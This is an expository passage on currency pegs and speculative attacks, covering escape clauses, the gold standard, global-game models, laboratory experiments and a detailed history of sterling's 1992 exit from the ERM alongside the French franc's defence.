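When investors doubt a government's commitment to its peg, it may try to reassure them by showing how much pain it will bear. In Krugman's account this works for a while, because investors learn that the government would lose a lot by abandoning the peg. Masson and Drazen (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, argue that it can also increase their doubts, because even a tough government will devalue if unemployment gets high enough, and defending the peg now may raise unemployment later.

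The earlier figures illustrate this, if one ignores how people's doubts affect the peg itself. Suppose people think the government's exit cost is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4, so that it will devalue once pressure passes either 1.73 or 2.83. They expect pressure next year to be 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, each equally likely. The government would devalue only if its exit cost were 1.5 and pressure were 2.5, so they put the chance of a devaluation next year at one in six.

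Suppose pressure reaches 2 this year and the government keeps the peg, which proves its exit cost is 4. If unemployment disappears by next year, the chance of a devaluation falls to zero. But if defending the peg leaves unemployment that adds 1 to next year's pressure, the possible values become 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and even this government will devalue at 3.5. The chance of a devaluation has then risen to one in three, although everybody knows the government is tough.

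Masson and Drazen tested the idea that when unemployment persists, a tough policy in one period can make a promise not to devalue less credible in the next. They found support for it in the gap between French and German interest rates.

Masson (1994), in *The Credibility of the United Kingdom's Commitment to the ERM*, applied a similar model to the gap between British and German long-term interest rates from 1990 to 1992. He estimated that doubts about whether the British government was truly committed declined steadily during its membership of the Exchange Rate Mechanism, while rising unemployment made investors less sure that even a committed government could keep its commitment. The interest-rate gap alone doesn't show why investors were worried, so the division between the two kinds of doubt depends on Masson's model being roughly right.

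Doubts about a peg and unemployment can also make each other worse. In *The Persistence of Unemployment Under a Fixed Exchange Rate Peg*, Jeanne models a peg with an escape clause. In the model, higher unemployment makes people expect a devaluation, which raises interest rates and so raises unemployment further. Unemployment then tends to be higher and to fall more slowly. This is a serious weakness in any clause that lets a government leave its peg when unemployment is high, because doubts about the peg help cause that unemployment.

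### The gold standard's wartime exception

The classical gold standard had an escape clause with a different trigger. Each country fixed the price of gold in its own currency and let people exchange notes for gold at that price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that leading countries understood this as a rule with an exception for major wars. A government could suspend payments in gold, print money and borrow, as long as it restored the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. People who lent to it in paper money could then expect repayment in money worth its old weight in gold. A government that broke its word would find it harder to borrow in the next war.

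Britain used the exception in February 1797, when France was threatening to invade and a run on the country's banks had drained the Bank of England's gold. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821. The pound lost value, and Parliament argued about who was to blame but said little about giving up the old price. After the war ended in 1815, the Bank asked for postponements as target dates in 1816 and 1818 approached. Bordo and Kydland count these postponements as lapses from the rule. In 1819 Parliament set a timetable, and Britain returned to gold at the old price despite opposition from farming and industrial interests hurt by falling prices.

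Bordo and Kydland suggest that this success may have helped Britain pay for an even larger share of the First World War by borrowing and printing money. Britain went back to the old price again in 1925, after several years of painful deflation.

The American government came closer to breaking its promise. During the Civil War it issued paper dollars, called greenbacks, which it was expected to exchange for gold one day, but it set no date. Congress began to withdraw them in 1866 and stopped in 1868 after an outcry over falling prices. The law that set a date for the return to gold passed in 1875 by a majority of one, and the country returned to gold on 1 January 1879. Investors had nevertheless believed the return would happen. Bonds payable in greenbacks paid less interest than bonds payable in gold, which makes sense only if lenders expected greenbacks to rise in value. The lower interest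 is better evidence that the promise was credible than the return itself, which might have been luck.

Several conditions seem to have made the exception believable. Everyone could see whether there was a major war, and a government could hardly start one as an excuse to print money. Doubts about the pound also couldn't cause a war, whereas doubts about a modern peg can cause unemployment. The exception was also simple. Bordo and Kydland point out that a rule with many exceptions would be harder to understand and would leave the public unsure whether the government meant to obey it. Britain added an exception for banking panics and used it in 1847, 1857 and 1866, but it only let the Bank of England issue extra notes temporarily, and the Bank kept exchanging notes for gold.

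The promise to return at the old price let the public see clearly whether the government had kept its word. Other changes were harder to judge. In 1834 the United States raised the official value of gold from 15 to 16 times that of silver, presumably to keep both metals in use. But the market ratio was about 15.5, and at least one historian saw the change as a deliberate attempt to discredit the Second Bank of the United States, whose notes the new gold coins would replace.

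Past behaviour and the prospect of future borrowing gave governments a reason to comply, and some countries added legal protection. Sweden's parliament could change its gold standard laws only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between.

It was less clear when the exception ended than when it began. In Bordo and Kydland's formal version of the rule, the delay after a war is always the same. In practice, Britain took about six years to return to gold after each of its two wars and the United States took nearly fourteen, so for much of that time the public could not tell a long adjustment from a broken promise. The countries that followed the rule also had unusually strong reasons to do so, above all Britain, whose position as the world's financial centre depended on gold. *The gold standard as a rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1990), an earlier version of the paper, reports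 that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a desirable goal than as a rule they followed.

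## Speculative attacks as a coordination problem, in theory and in the laboratory

The models so far assume that everyone shares the same expectations, so that people either all trust the peg or all doubt it. In practice each speculator decides separately whether to sell, and has to guess what the others will do. Later theorists used that guessing to try to explain why an attack comes on one day rather than another, a question Obstfeld had left open.

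### Why each speculator has to guess about the others

A speculator attacks a currency by borrowing it and selling it for foreign money. If the peg breaks, she buys the currency back more cheaply, repays the loan and keeps the difference. If the peg holds, she loses the interest and trading costs. One person's sales rarely matter to a government, but mass selling can push it to abandon the peg.

Suppose a devaluation would earn each speculator who attacks 10, attacking costs 4 whether or not the peg breaks, and the peg breaks if at least half of all speculators attack.

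| | Fewer than half attack, peg holds | At least half attack, peg breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −4 | 6 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A speculator does best to do what the others do, whether that is attacking or staying out. All of them would earn more from a joint attack, but anyone who joins a failed attack loses 4. Attacking is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of success is above 40%, since 0.4 × 10 = 4.

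Let the strength of the peg be the percentage of speculators who must attack to break it; this strength falls as fundamentals get worse. If it is below 0, the government would abandon the peg even if nobody attacked, and if it is above 100, the government would keep the peg even if everybody did. Strengths between 0 and 100 form the zone of multiple equilibria, provided all speculators know exactly how strong the peg is.

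### How small disagreements produce a single threshold

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, dropped that last assumption. In their model, which economists call a global game, each speculator sees a slightly different private signal of the fundamentals that is close to the truth. The zone then shrinks to one threshold. The peg breaks if fundamentals are worse than the threshold and survives if they are better.

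A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. The payoffs are the same as in the table, and each speculator's estimate of the peg's strength can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, with every error equally likely.

The reasoning starts with the weakest pegs. A speculator with an estimate of 2 knows that the true strength lies between −8 and 12, so there is a 40% chance that it is below zero and the peg will break by itself. That is enough for anyone with an estimate below 2 to attack, even if she thinks nobody else will. At a true strength of 10, a tenth of all speculators have estimates below 2, which is just enough to break the peg. So the peg breaks at any strength up to 10. Knowing this, speculators with estimates up to 12 will attack too, which breaks the peg at any strength up to 18.3, and so on.

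The same reasoning works downwards from the strongest pegs. A speculator with an estimate above 102 stays out even if she thinks everyone else will attack, because the chance that the peg's strength is below 100 is less than 40%. If those speculators stay out, the peg survives at any strength above 93.3, so speculators with slightly lower estimates have reason to stay out as well.

| Steps of reasoning | Peg certain to break below | Peg certain to survive above |
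|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 87.8 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 83.1 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 66.5 |
| 20 | 58.4 | 61.0 |

Both columns converge on 60. With smaller errors, each step is shorter and the reasoning takes more steps, but it still ends at 60. The reasoning fails to start only when there are no errors at all, and then the whole zone from 0 to 100 remains.

Morris and Shin's own proof is shorter. Attacking becomes more attractive to each speculator as more of the others attack. If everyone attacks when their signal is below some cutoff, a speculator whose signal is exactly at the cutoff gains less from attacking the stronger the peg is at that point. So she breaks even at only one cutoff, and Morris and Shin show that no other pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, used step-by-step elimination, as in the example.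 They found that the result holds for a wider range of error distributions, and even when speculators can base their decisions on irrelevant events.

Tiny errors matter so much because they remove common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A speculator with an estimate of 45 knows that the peg would survive if nobody attacked, since its strength is at least 35. She also knows that everyone else knows this, because no other estimate can be below 25. But a speculator with an estimate of 25 would have to allow for someone with an estimate of 5, who could not rule out a strength below zero. A peg can therefore fall even though every speculator knows it could have survived.

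Morris and Shin offer this as an explanation of why attacks happen when they do. They write that, by most accounts, speculators could have broken the European pegs for at least two years before the crisis of 1992, and the Mexican peg for perhaps a year before it fell. In the model, an attack comes when fundamentals pass the threshold, not when the mood changes. Krugman's backward reasoning also led to a single date, but it was the earliest date at which an attack could succeed, which in the example would be when strength falls to 100. Morris and Shin's speculators wait until it reaches 60, because before then each of them doubts that enough others will join.

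They also suggest that minor news, such as the 1994 rumours of unrest in the Mexican state of Chiapas, can set off an attack if people interpret it differently, because each speculator then wonders what the others now believe. This goes further than the formal model, where speculators disagree from the beginning.

### Trading costs, capital controls and announcements

With a single threshold, an economist can calculate what a policy does to the chance of an attack. When errors are very small, the threshold satisfies

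(1 − a) × R = t

where a is the share of speculators needed to break the peg, R is the gain from a devaluation and t is the cost of attacking. A speculator right at the cutoff has no idea whether her estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so she treats every possible number of attackers as equally likely. If 60% must attack, she puts the chance of success at 40%.

The formula comes from Heinemann (2000), a comment on Morris and Shin's *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. Morris and Shin had put the chance of success at one half in every case, which is right only if half of the speculators are needed. The correction changes their conclusion that limiting the money available to speculators would do little if speculators were well informed. If capital controls shut out a quarter of the speculators in the example, the peg breaks only if 60% of those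 who remain would be enough to break it. That is 45% of the original number, so the threshold falls from 60 to 45.

Taxing currency trades also protects the peg by making an attack more expensive. Raising the cost of an attack from 4 to 5 lowers the threshold from 60 to 50. Morris and Shin thought such a tax would have little effect where an attack would have drastic consequences, which is where a government would most want it to work. Under Heinemann's formula, however, even a small tax may have a large effect in those cases.

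Morris and Shin argue that a government can steady the market with a prominent announcement, provided that every speculator can see that the others have received it too. Their example is the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico, which they believe worked more through its publicity than through the money. But an announcement that restores common knowledge also restores the zone of multiple equilibria. Speculators might then settle on staying out, which would save a peg of strength 50 that would have broken under private information, or they might settle on attacking, which would break a peg of strength 70 that would have been safe. The advice therefore suits a government whose peg is in danger better than one whose peg is fairly strong.

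### Prices and visible defences as public information

The single threshold depends on private information being precise enough relative to public information. That condition may fail in a currency market, where everyone watches the same prices. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, added a financial market to the model. The price pools what individual traders know and so works as a noisy public signal. When private information is very precise, multiple outcomes are certain to return, whereas in Morris and Shin's model it leaves only one. The results are similar when people watch one another's actions instead of a price.

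*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) showed that a government's own defence can have the same effect. In the paper's model, the government can make attacks more expensive, for instance by raising interest rates, before speculators decide what to do. Because this is costly for the government too, it defends neither a very weak peg, which isn't worth the cost of keeping, nor a very strong one, which hardly anyone will attack. Speculators who see a defence can therefore infer that the peg is of middling strength, where each speculator's best choice depends on what the others do.

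Suppose a peg's strength equals its value to the authority, so that a peg of strength 30 is worth 30, and that raising interest rates to a certain level costs the authority 30. If speculators back off at that level, authorities can save pegs stronger than 30, and only weaker pegs break. If speculators ignore interest rates, no authority raises them, and every peg below 60 breaks as before. If speculators back off only at a higher rate that costs the authority 50, pegs below 50 break. All three outcomes are possible with the same fundamentals, and the authority cannot choose among them, which Angeletos and colleagues call a policy trap.

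Not every speculator has to see the defence perfectly for the result to hold, but there must be many speculators. If the authority faced a single large speculator whose private information contained only tiny errors, there would be only one outcome. Some predictions hold whatever speculators expect. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, devaluation is always more likely when fundamentals are worse, and the authority mounts a costly defence only within a small range of moderate fundamentals. That range narrows as speculators become better informed.

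Together these replies seriously weaken the claim that attacks have a single predictable trigger, because real currency markets have both prices and visible defences. They do not affect the more basic point that speculators may hold back from an attack that would succeed because they are unsure whether others will join.

### Public and private information in the laboratory

In a real crisis, nobody can observe what each trader knew or expected others to do, but experimenters can control both. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the best-known test of Morris and Shin's model. According to their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, they recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona for 25 sessions of 15 people each, and the average payment in a session was between about 14 and 22 euros.

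The students never read the words "speculation" or "attack". They chose between option A, which paid a safe 20 or 50 points, and option B, which paid a different number of points each time, but only if enough of the group chose it. A higher number stood for a weaker peg, so fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In one version, B paid 44 points if at least nine of the 15 chose it and nothing otherwise. At the Frankfurt conversion rate, 44 points were worth about 11 euro cents. In 13 sessions, everyone saw the exact number. In the other 12, each student saw a private hint that could be up to 10 points off. Every student made 160 choices.

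About 92% of first-time players' strategies were to choose A for low numbers and B for high ones. The table shows the number above which attacks generally succeeded, so a lower number means more attacks.

| Safe payment | Students needed when B pays 50 | Threshold best for the group | Theory with private hints | Observed, public number | Observed, private hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
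| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

Students attacked less when the safe payment was higher and when success needed more people, as the theory predicts. But the theory's exact figures were often wrong. With a safe payment of 50, students attacked much more readily than predicted and came close to the threshold that was best for the group. The results for attacks that needed five students come from only two sessions for each kind of information.

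Attacks were no harder to predict in the sessions where everyone saw the number, as they should have been if public information made outcomes arbitrary. Nearly every group with public information quickly settled on a threshold and kept to it. These thresholds were about 2.5 points lower than with private hints, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about three percentage points.

With a safe payment of 20 and the harder condition for success, first-time groups with public information settled on thresholds from about 33 to 48. That spread is weak evidence for multiple equilibria, because groups with private hints ranged almost as widely, from 38 to 50, and the theory allows them only one threshold. Part of the differences between groups came from experience. Groups that had begun with a safe payment of 50, when a successful attack took fewer people, attacked at thresholds about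 five points lower than first-time groups once the payment fell to 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these students had learned to trust the group to coordinate.

A follow-up experiment by Cornand, *Speculative Attacks and Informational Structure* (2006), gave students one private signal and one public signal. They focused on the public signal, which made crises rarer and easier to predict. Students attacked more successfully when both signals were public. A central bank may therefore do better to issue one clear statement than several.

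### Attacks that build up over time

Real speculators don't all decide at the same moment, so they can watch an attack gather, join late or pull out. *Speculative Attacks* (Cheung and Friedman, 2008) reports an experiment that allowed this, run at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 12 sessions of 4 to 11 students, who earned $20.90 on average. During each 90-second period, students could switch freely between waiting and attacking. Waiting earned 100 points per period. Attacking earned nothing until the attack succeeded, when everyone attacking at that moment got a bonus of 100 points, usually worth 20 cents. Students who joined early therefore gave up points they could have earned by waiting, but those who joined too late missed the bonus. The share of players needed for an attack to succeed started at 110% and fell during the period to a level that differed each time.

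Attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 periods in which they were possible. When weaker fundamentals lowered the share needed for an attack to succeed by ten percentage points, the chance of success at any given moment about doubled. The chance rose gradually as fundamentals weakened, whereas in Morris and Shin's model it jumps suddenly at a threshold.

Information mattered far more than in the experiment with simultaneous choices. When players were of equal size and could see both the share needed and the number already attacking, attacks had succeeded in over 70% of cases by the time three quarters of the players were needed. When they could see neither, the figure was about 20%. Players were much more likely to join an attack that was close to succeeding, and some apparently attacked briefly to encourage the rest. Cheung and Friedman also describe an experiment by Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels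 in which traders moved one after another and attacks tended either to spread or to die out. This fits Angeletos and Werning's argument that multiple outcomes become possible again when people can watch one another.

These findings conflict with the common view among policymakers that openness discourages attacks. But in the experiments, the information players received did not depend on the strength of the peg. A real central bank chooses what to publish, and if it stops publishing its reserves, speculators may assume they are low. Openness could therefore still be the better policy outside the laboratory.

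In some periods one player counted as three or five people, to imitate a large investor such as George Soros. Attacks succeeded almost 30% sooner in those periods. Whether the large player counted as three or five, or knew more than the others, made no clear difference. In theory, a large speculator can lead by attacking first, but these players usually joined later than the small ones, when the attack was closer to success.

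### More precise information

Szkup and Trevino tested a more exact prediction of the theory in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020). In their experiment, 202 New York University undergraduates played 50 rounds in pairs and earned $30 on average. Each student could pay 18 tokens to take a risky action. For most values of a hidden number, the action paid that number of tokens if her partner also took it and nothing otherwise. With complete information, a pair would do best if both students took the action whenever the number was above 18. The table gives the signal of the hidden number above which students took the risk.

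| Typical error in the signal | Theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Several outcomes possible | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

According to the theory, students should take fewer risks as their signals become more precise, because someone near the threshold becomes less sure what her partner will do. Instead, the students took more risks, and with perfect information over 77% of them used exactly the threshold that was best for the pair.

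To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked another 58 of the 202 students what they believed. The students judged the hidden number accurately, at least when signals were fairly precise, but they were too optimistic that their partner would take the risk when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were vague. They seem to have confused knowing the fundamentals with knowing their partner. If speculators make the same mistake, clear economic data will make them bolder than the theory predicts. Two people who stay paired can coordinate much more easily than a market can, although results were similar in a check where partners changed each round.

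In an experiment reported in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) compared a coordination game with a version in which each person decided alone. People bought too much information in both, but they relied too heavily on their private information only when the outcome depended on someone else.

All the experiments described in detail used small payments, and the subjects were mostly or entirely undergraduates. A failed attack cost them at most a few dollars, so they may have been more willing to bet that others would join than a professional trader who could lose a job or a fund. The direction of the effects, such as fewer attacks when attacking costs more, probably carries over to real markets better than the size of the thresholds.

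A more serious limitation is that nobody in these experiments played a government that could raise interest rates, hide bad news or lose its nerve. A fixed rule decided how many attackers were enough for an attack to succeed, so the experiments do not test the argument about policy traps. Cheung and Friedman left the government out to isolate how speculators coordinate, and they proposed a further experiment in which a player acting as the central bank would control what the speculators could see.

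## Sterling's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992

The government played a central part in sterling's crisis, unlike in the experiments. Within two weeks in September 1992 it borrowed reserves, raised interest rates and then took sterling out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) on the 16th.

### Joining at a bad moment

Britain joined the ERM on 8 October 1990 at a central rate of DM2.95 to the pound. The pound could move 6% either side of that rate, between DM2.77 and DM3.13, according to the University of Portsmouth. Naef writes in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* that the government joined to bring down inflation, not out of enthusiasm for Europe. John Major arranged the entry as Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister) and soon afterwards succeeded Margaret Thatcher as prime minister.

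Some Treasury officials had long doubted that Britain could defend such a peg. OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) quotes a paper they wrote years before entry, in which they warned that intervention "would be of very limited use" if sterling came under pressure.

The ERM had also become harder to run. Its members changed their rates eleven times between 1979 and January 1987 (Eichengreen and Wyplosz, *The Unstable EMS*, 1993). Capital controls gave them time to agree on each change before speculators could sell the weaker currency. Most members had removed those controls by 1990 as part of the European single market. After that, even talk of a devaluation could drive money out of a country, and members more or less stopped changing their rates.

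Germany reunified in the same month that Britain joined the ERM, and the German government borrowed heavily to support the east. To contain inflation, the Bundesbank raised its discount rate from 6% at the end of 1989 to 8.75% in July 1992 (Eichengreen and Naef, 2020, *Imported or Home Grown?*). The other ERM members had to keep their rates high too.

Britain was in recession and needed lower interest rates. Most mortgages had variable rates, so any increase soon raised homeowners' payments, and the governing Conservative party had made home ownership one of its main promises.

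Norman Lamont, Major's successor as Chancellor, had private doubts. In IPPR's *1992 and all that*, his former speechwriter recalls that he and a colleague told Lamont after the April 1992 election that sterling was overvalued. Lamont broadly agreed, but asked for a speech making the best possible case for staying in. The speech included a prediction that leaving would bring higher inflation and interest rates. Calling exit a disaster makes it more embarrassing for a minister to leave later, but does nothing to reduce the pressure on the peg.

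### From the Danish vote to the lira's devaluation

The Maastricht Treaty offered a single currency to countries that met several conditions, including two years of stable exchange rates. When Danish voters rejected the treaty on 2 June 1992, investors had reason to doubt that governments would keep accepting high interest rates to qualify. The Italian lira fell to the bottom of its band.

Eichengreen and Naef built a daily index of the pressure on each currency from its fall against the mark, the gap between its interest rate and Germany's, and the amount its central bank spent to support it. By this measure, Finland and Sweden were already under heavy pressure in April, while sterling was under little pressure even after the Danish vote.

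The British government made its promise increasingly emphatic. OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today's central bankers* (2022) reports that Lamont said on 26 August that Britain would do "whatever is necessary" to stay in the ERM, and that Major ruled out "the devaluers' option" six days before the exit. In between, the Treasury arranged a foreign loan of 10 billion ECU, worth about $14.5 billion.

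At a meeting of European finance ministers in Bath on 4 and 5 September, Lamont also pressed the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, to cut German interest rates. Schlesinger would say only that he saw no immediate need to raise them, but Lamont presented this to the press as a firm promise. Three days later, Schlesinger refused to let Europe's central bankers repeat the statement. Around the same time, he met the investor George Soros, who left convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall.

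Pressure on the lira reached a new high on Friday 11 September, and the Bundesbank stopped supporting it that weekend. On Sunday, European governments announced that the lira would fall by 7% against the other ERM currencies from Monday 14 September. The Bundesbank cut its discount rate by half a percentage point in return. Britain refused to devalue alongside Italy, and the Bank of England's dealers noted that Monday that the market saw sterling as the next candidate for devaluation.

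On Tuesday evening, after the London market had closed, Schlesinger told two newspapers that a wider change in exchange rates would have worked better and that he could not rule out further pressure. News agencies were reporting his remarks by 8 pm.

### 16 September

Naef reconstructs the next day from the dealers' reports and from a note by William Allen, who ran the Bank of England's intervention.

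| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Overnight | Sterling trades below its ERM floor |
| 8.00 to 8.30 | The Bank openly buys £325 million, and £300 million more soon afterwards |
| 9.00 | Its purchases pass £1 billion, about 8% of the day's eventual total |
| 11.00 | The government raises interest rates from 10% to 12% |
| 14.15 | The government announces a rise to 15% from the next day |
| 16.00 | The Bank tells other central banks that Britain is leaving temporarily |
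| About 19.30 | Lamont announces the suspension of membership |

The Bank normally announced rate rises at 9.45, and Naef takes the delay until 11.00 as a sign that ministers were still arguing. By the end of the day the Bank had sold about $22 billion of foreign currency.

The Bank had advised the government to leave sooner. Ministers hoped to temporarily suspend the whole ERM so that Britain would not have to leave it. But the French government needed the ERM to stay in operation until 20 September, when France was to vote on the Maastricht Treaty. Britain left alone, and the rise in interest rates to 15% never took effect. Italy left later that night, and Spain devalued by 5%.

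### What the defence cost

The $22 billion, often mistaken for a loss, is the amount of foreign currency the Bank sold that day. The Bank received pounds in exchange, so the cost depends on how much value those pounds later lost. The Herald puts sales over all of August and September at almost $40 billion.

Suppose the Bank sells DM277 for £100 at the bottom of the band, and the pound then falls to DM2.40. Buying the marks back would cost about £115, so the intervention has left the Bank about £15 worse off.

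Treasury officials estimated the cost of the whole defence by comparing the actual value of the reserves at later dates with what it would have been without any intervention. They arrived at $4.9 billion, or £3.3 billion, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*. Most of this was a gain that the government missed by selling foreign currency before it rose. Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses* gives a figure of £800 million for the reserves lost in supporting the pound between April and September.

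The government published these papers in February 2005 after freedom of information requests. The estimate depends on when the loss is measured. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) uses February 1994. Another minute, HM Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993. The method also assumes that the pound would have fallen just as far if the Bank had done nothing.

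Larger figures have circulated, including the £4 billion in the headline of The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*. The Independent reported elsewhere that Lamont objected to calling intervention a cost, since it swaps one currency for another. His objection is a good reason not to treat the $22 billion as a loss, but swapping into a currency that is about to fall does cost money.

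### The limits of German support

On paper, other central banks had to help Britain defend the pound. When two ERM currencies reached the limit of their band, the founding agreement required both central banks to intervene, with no ceiling on the amount. The central bank with the stronger currency also had to lend the other unlimited amounts of its own currency, to be repaid within a few months.

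The Bundesbank had reserved the right from the start to stop supporting weak currencies. Buying them with newly created marks increased the German money supply, and the Bundesbank was legally required to keep prices stable. In November 1978 its president, Otmar Emminger, wrote to the German government that if intervention threatened price stability, he expected the government to change the exchange rate or release the bank from its obligation to intervene. The economics minister told the German parliament the following month that the Bundesbank could decline to intervene. Eichengreen and Wyplosz say that this was poorly understood for years because capital controls and regular devaluations meant that no country needed unlimited support.

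The Bundesbank appears to have used this exemption against Italy. It had spent about $4 billion supporting the lira in early September, and the German money supply was growing by nearly 10% a year, against a target of 3.5% to 5.5%. Eichengreen and Wyplosz argue that a promise of unlimited support was time-inconsistent, easy to make in advance but hard to keep in a crisis. Britain's commitment to its peg therefore relied partly on this promise, which had the same weakness.

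The Bundesbank did only what the rules required to support sterling. It bought £809 million on 16 September, once the pound was at its floor. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, complained afterwards that it had bought only for Britain's account, so Britain carried the risk of loss on those purchases as well as on its own.

Lamont also accused the Bundesbank of talking the pound down, citing at least five occasions. Eichengreen and Wyplosz found a similar series of remarks by its officials between 25 August and 16 September. They raised the possibility, which they could not test, that the bank wanted to keep weaker members out of a future monetary union. A simpler possible explanation is that the Bundesbank had wanted the mark to rise against other ERM currencies since 1990, and those countries' governments kept refusing. Schlesinger later wrote that he regretted his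 part in making sterling's position worse.

### Why higher interest rates persuaded nobody

Raising interest rates from 10% to 15% would be drastic for a household with a mortgage, but would hardly matter to an investor expecting a devaluation within days. An even chance of a 5% devaluation within two weeks means an expected loss of 2.5%, while five extra percentage points of annual interest earn about 0.2% in that time. Eichengreen and Wyplosz calculate that investors would need an annual interest rate of 85% to make holding the currency worthwhile, or 762% if they were 90% sure of a 10% devaluation.

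Sweden raised its overnight rate to 500%, so rates on that scale were possible, but they were bearable only for a short time. Eichengreen and Wyplosz show this using a mortgage that normally costs 10% a year.

| Money market rate during the defence | Mortgage cost over the year if it lasts two weeks | If it lasts three months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| 100% | 12.8% | 27.7% |

The British government could have tolerated a brief period of high interest rates if that had been sure to save the peg. But a peg in the zone of multiple equilibria is open to attack again as soon as rates come down, so the government might have had to keep them high for months. Investors could see that it would not impose that on homeowners in a recession. Raising rates also gave the government more reason to abandon the peg later, as in Masson and Drazen's argument about toughness.

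Sterling's exit supports second-generation models of currency crises, such as Obstfeld's, over models in which a peg ends because reserves run out. Britain ran out of its own reserves on 16 September, but it could have borrowed more if ministers had been willing to raise rates far enough to stop the outflow. Currency traders gave a similar explanation when Eichengreen and Wyplosz surveyed 560 of them in February 1993 and received 132 replies. About 65% said that fear that higher rates would damage the domestic economy was a very important reason why central banks gave up, while 23% said the same of reserves always being insufficient. The gap is wide, although the traders were explaining the crisis after the event and most of those asked did not reply.

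### How France held on

Speculators turned to the French franc on 17 September. Over the next nine days, the Banque de France spent $35 billion, about 50% more than the Bank of England had spent on Black Wednesday. French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty on 20 September, and the pressure eased about a week later. Intervention loses money mainly when it fails. Within 23 trading days, the Banque de France had bought back all the reserves it had sold, and Naef calculates that it made a profit of over 1 billion francs because the franc had risen in the meantime.

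France had several advantages over Britain in defending its peg. Its inflation was lower than Germany's, so it had less need to devalue. The Banque de France protected French banks from the highest short-term rates by continuing to lend to them at lower rates. France also had more to gain from keeping the peg, since it wanted the single currency and Britain had negotiated the right to stay out. The Bundesbank gave the franc far more support than the pound, probably because a monetary union without France would have been of little political use to Germany.

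The table gives Eichengreen and Naef's figures for net sales of foreign currency from June 1992 to the start of August 1993. Liquid liabilities are roughly a country's cash and bank deposits.

| Country | Net sales | Share of liquid liabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $20.3 billion | 2.3% | Left the ERM in September 1992 |
| Italy | $32.2 billion | 3.3% | Left the ERM in September 1992 |
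| France | $68.9 billion | 6.0% | Held its rate until August 1993 |
| Spain | $45.5 billion | 8.2% | Devalued three times but stayed in |
| Sweden | $56.8 billion | 40.1% | Gave up its peg in November 1992 |

Britain's figure is low partly because it stopped defending the pound after one day. But Sweden spent far more for its size than France did and still lost its peg, so the amount spent does not explain which countries kept theirs.

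Even France's commitment had limits. In 1993 the Banque de France cut interest rates to fight unemployment, hoping that Germany would follow. The two governments failed to agree, and when the Bundesbank left its discount rate unchanged on 29 July, speculators attacked again. The Bundesbank spent about DM47 billion supporting the franc in two days, though according to OMFIF the German bank insisted that France bear the risk. On 2 August, ERM members widened their bands from 2.25% to 15% on either side. France had avoided a formal devaluation, but its commitment now allowed large movements in the franc.

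### What investors had expected

If a worsening economy had made sterling's exit foreseeable, interest rates should have reflected it. In *European Exchange Rate Credibility Before the Fall*, Rose and Svensson looked for such signs in daily data from 1979 onward. They measured the fear of a devaluation by subtracting their estimate of the currency's ordinary movements inside the band from the interest-rate gap. They found few signs of poor credibility in the ERM before late August 1992. They also had difficulty linking expectations of a devaluation to economic conditions, although lower inflation seemed to improve credibility.

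Forward exchange rates, at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later, were no better as a warning. Eichengreen and Wyplosz report that sterling's one-year forward rate stayed inside its band even in the days before the lira's devaluation. The forward rates for France and Denmark fell outside their bands over the summer, but both countries kept their pegs that autumn. Sterling's wider band made it easier for its forward rate to stay inside, but anyone relying on this measure would have worried about France and Denmark rather than Britain.

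Eichengreen and Wyplosz conclude that the attacks were probably self-fulfilling. Unemployment was rising across Europe, they note, but speculators attacked only some currencies, and few countries apart from Italy had clearly lost competitiveness. They also argue that an attack could change policy, because a country forced to devalue might no longer qualify for the single currency and would then have no reason to keep interest rates high. They cite Britain as evidence, where the same government and Chancellor halved the discount rate after sterling left the mechanism.

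This explanation suits Italy or Spain better than Britain, which had not committed to joining the single currency. The rate cut is also weak evidence because, as Garber objected, the government might have cut rates anyway. Lamont's speechwriter thought sterling was clearly overvalued because Britain had a large trade deficit even in a deep recession.

Naef considers Schlesinger's interview the most important cause of sterling's exit. Pressure on sterling was moderate until the evening of 15 September, then rose to the highest level of any currency in his data, which cover 1986 to 1995. To estimate what would have happened without the interview, he forecast the pressure on sterling from German interest rates, the dollar and the pressure on four other currencies. The actual pressure was far higher than the forecast, and he concludes that nothing but the interview would have driven Britain out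 at that point.

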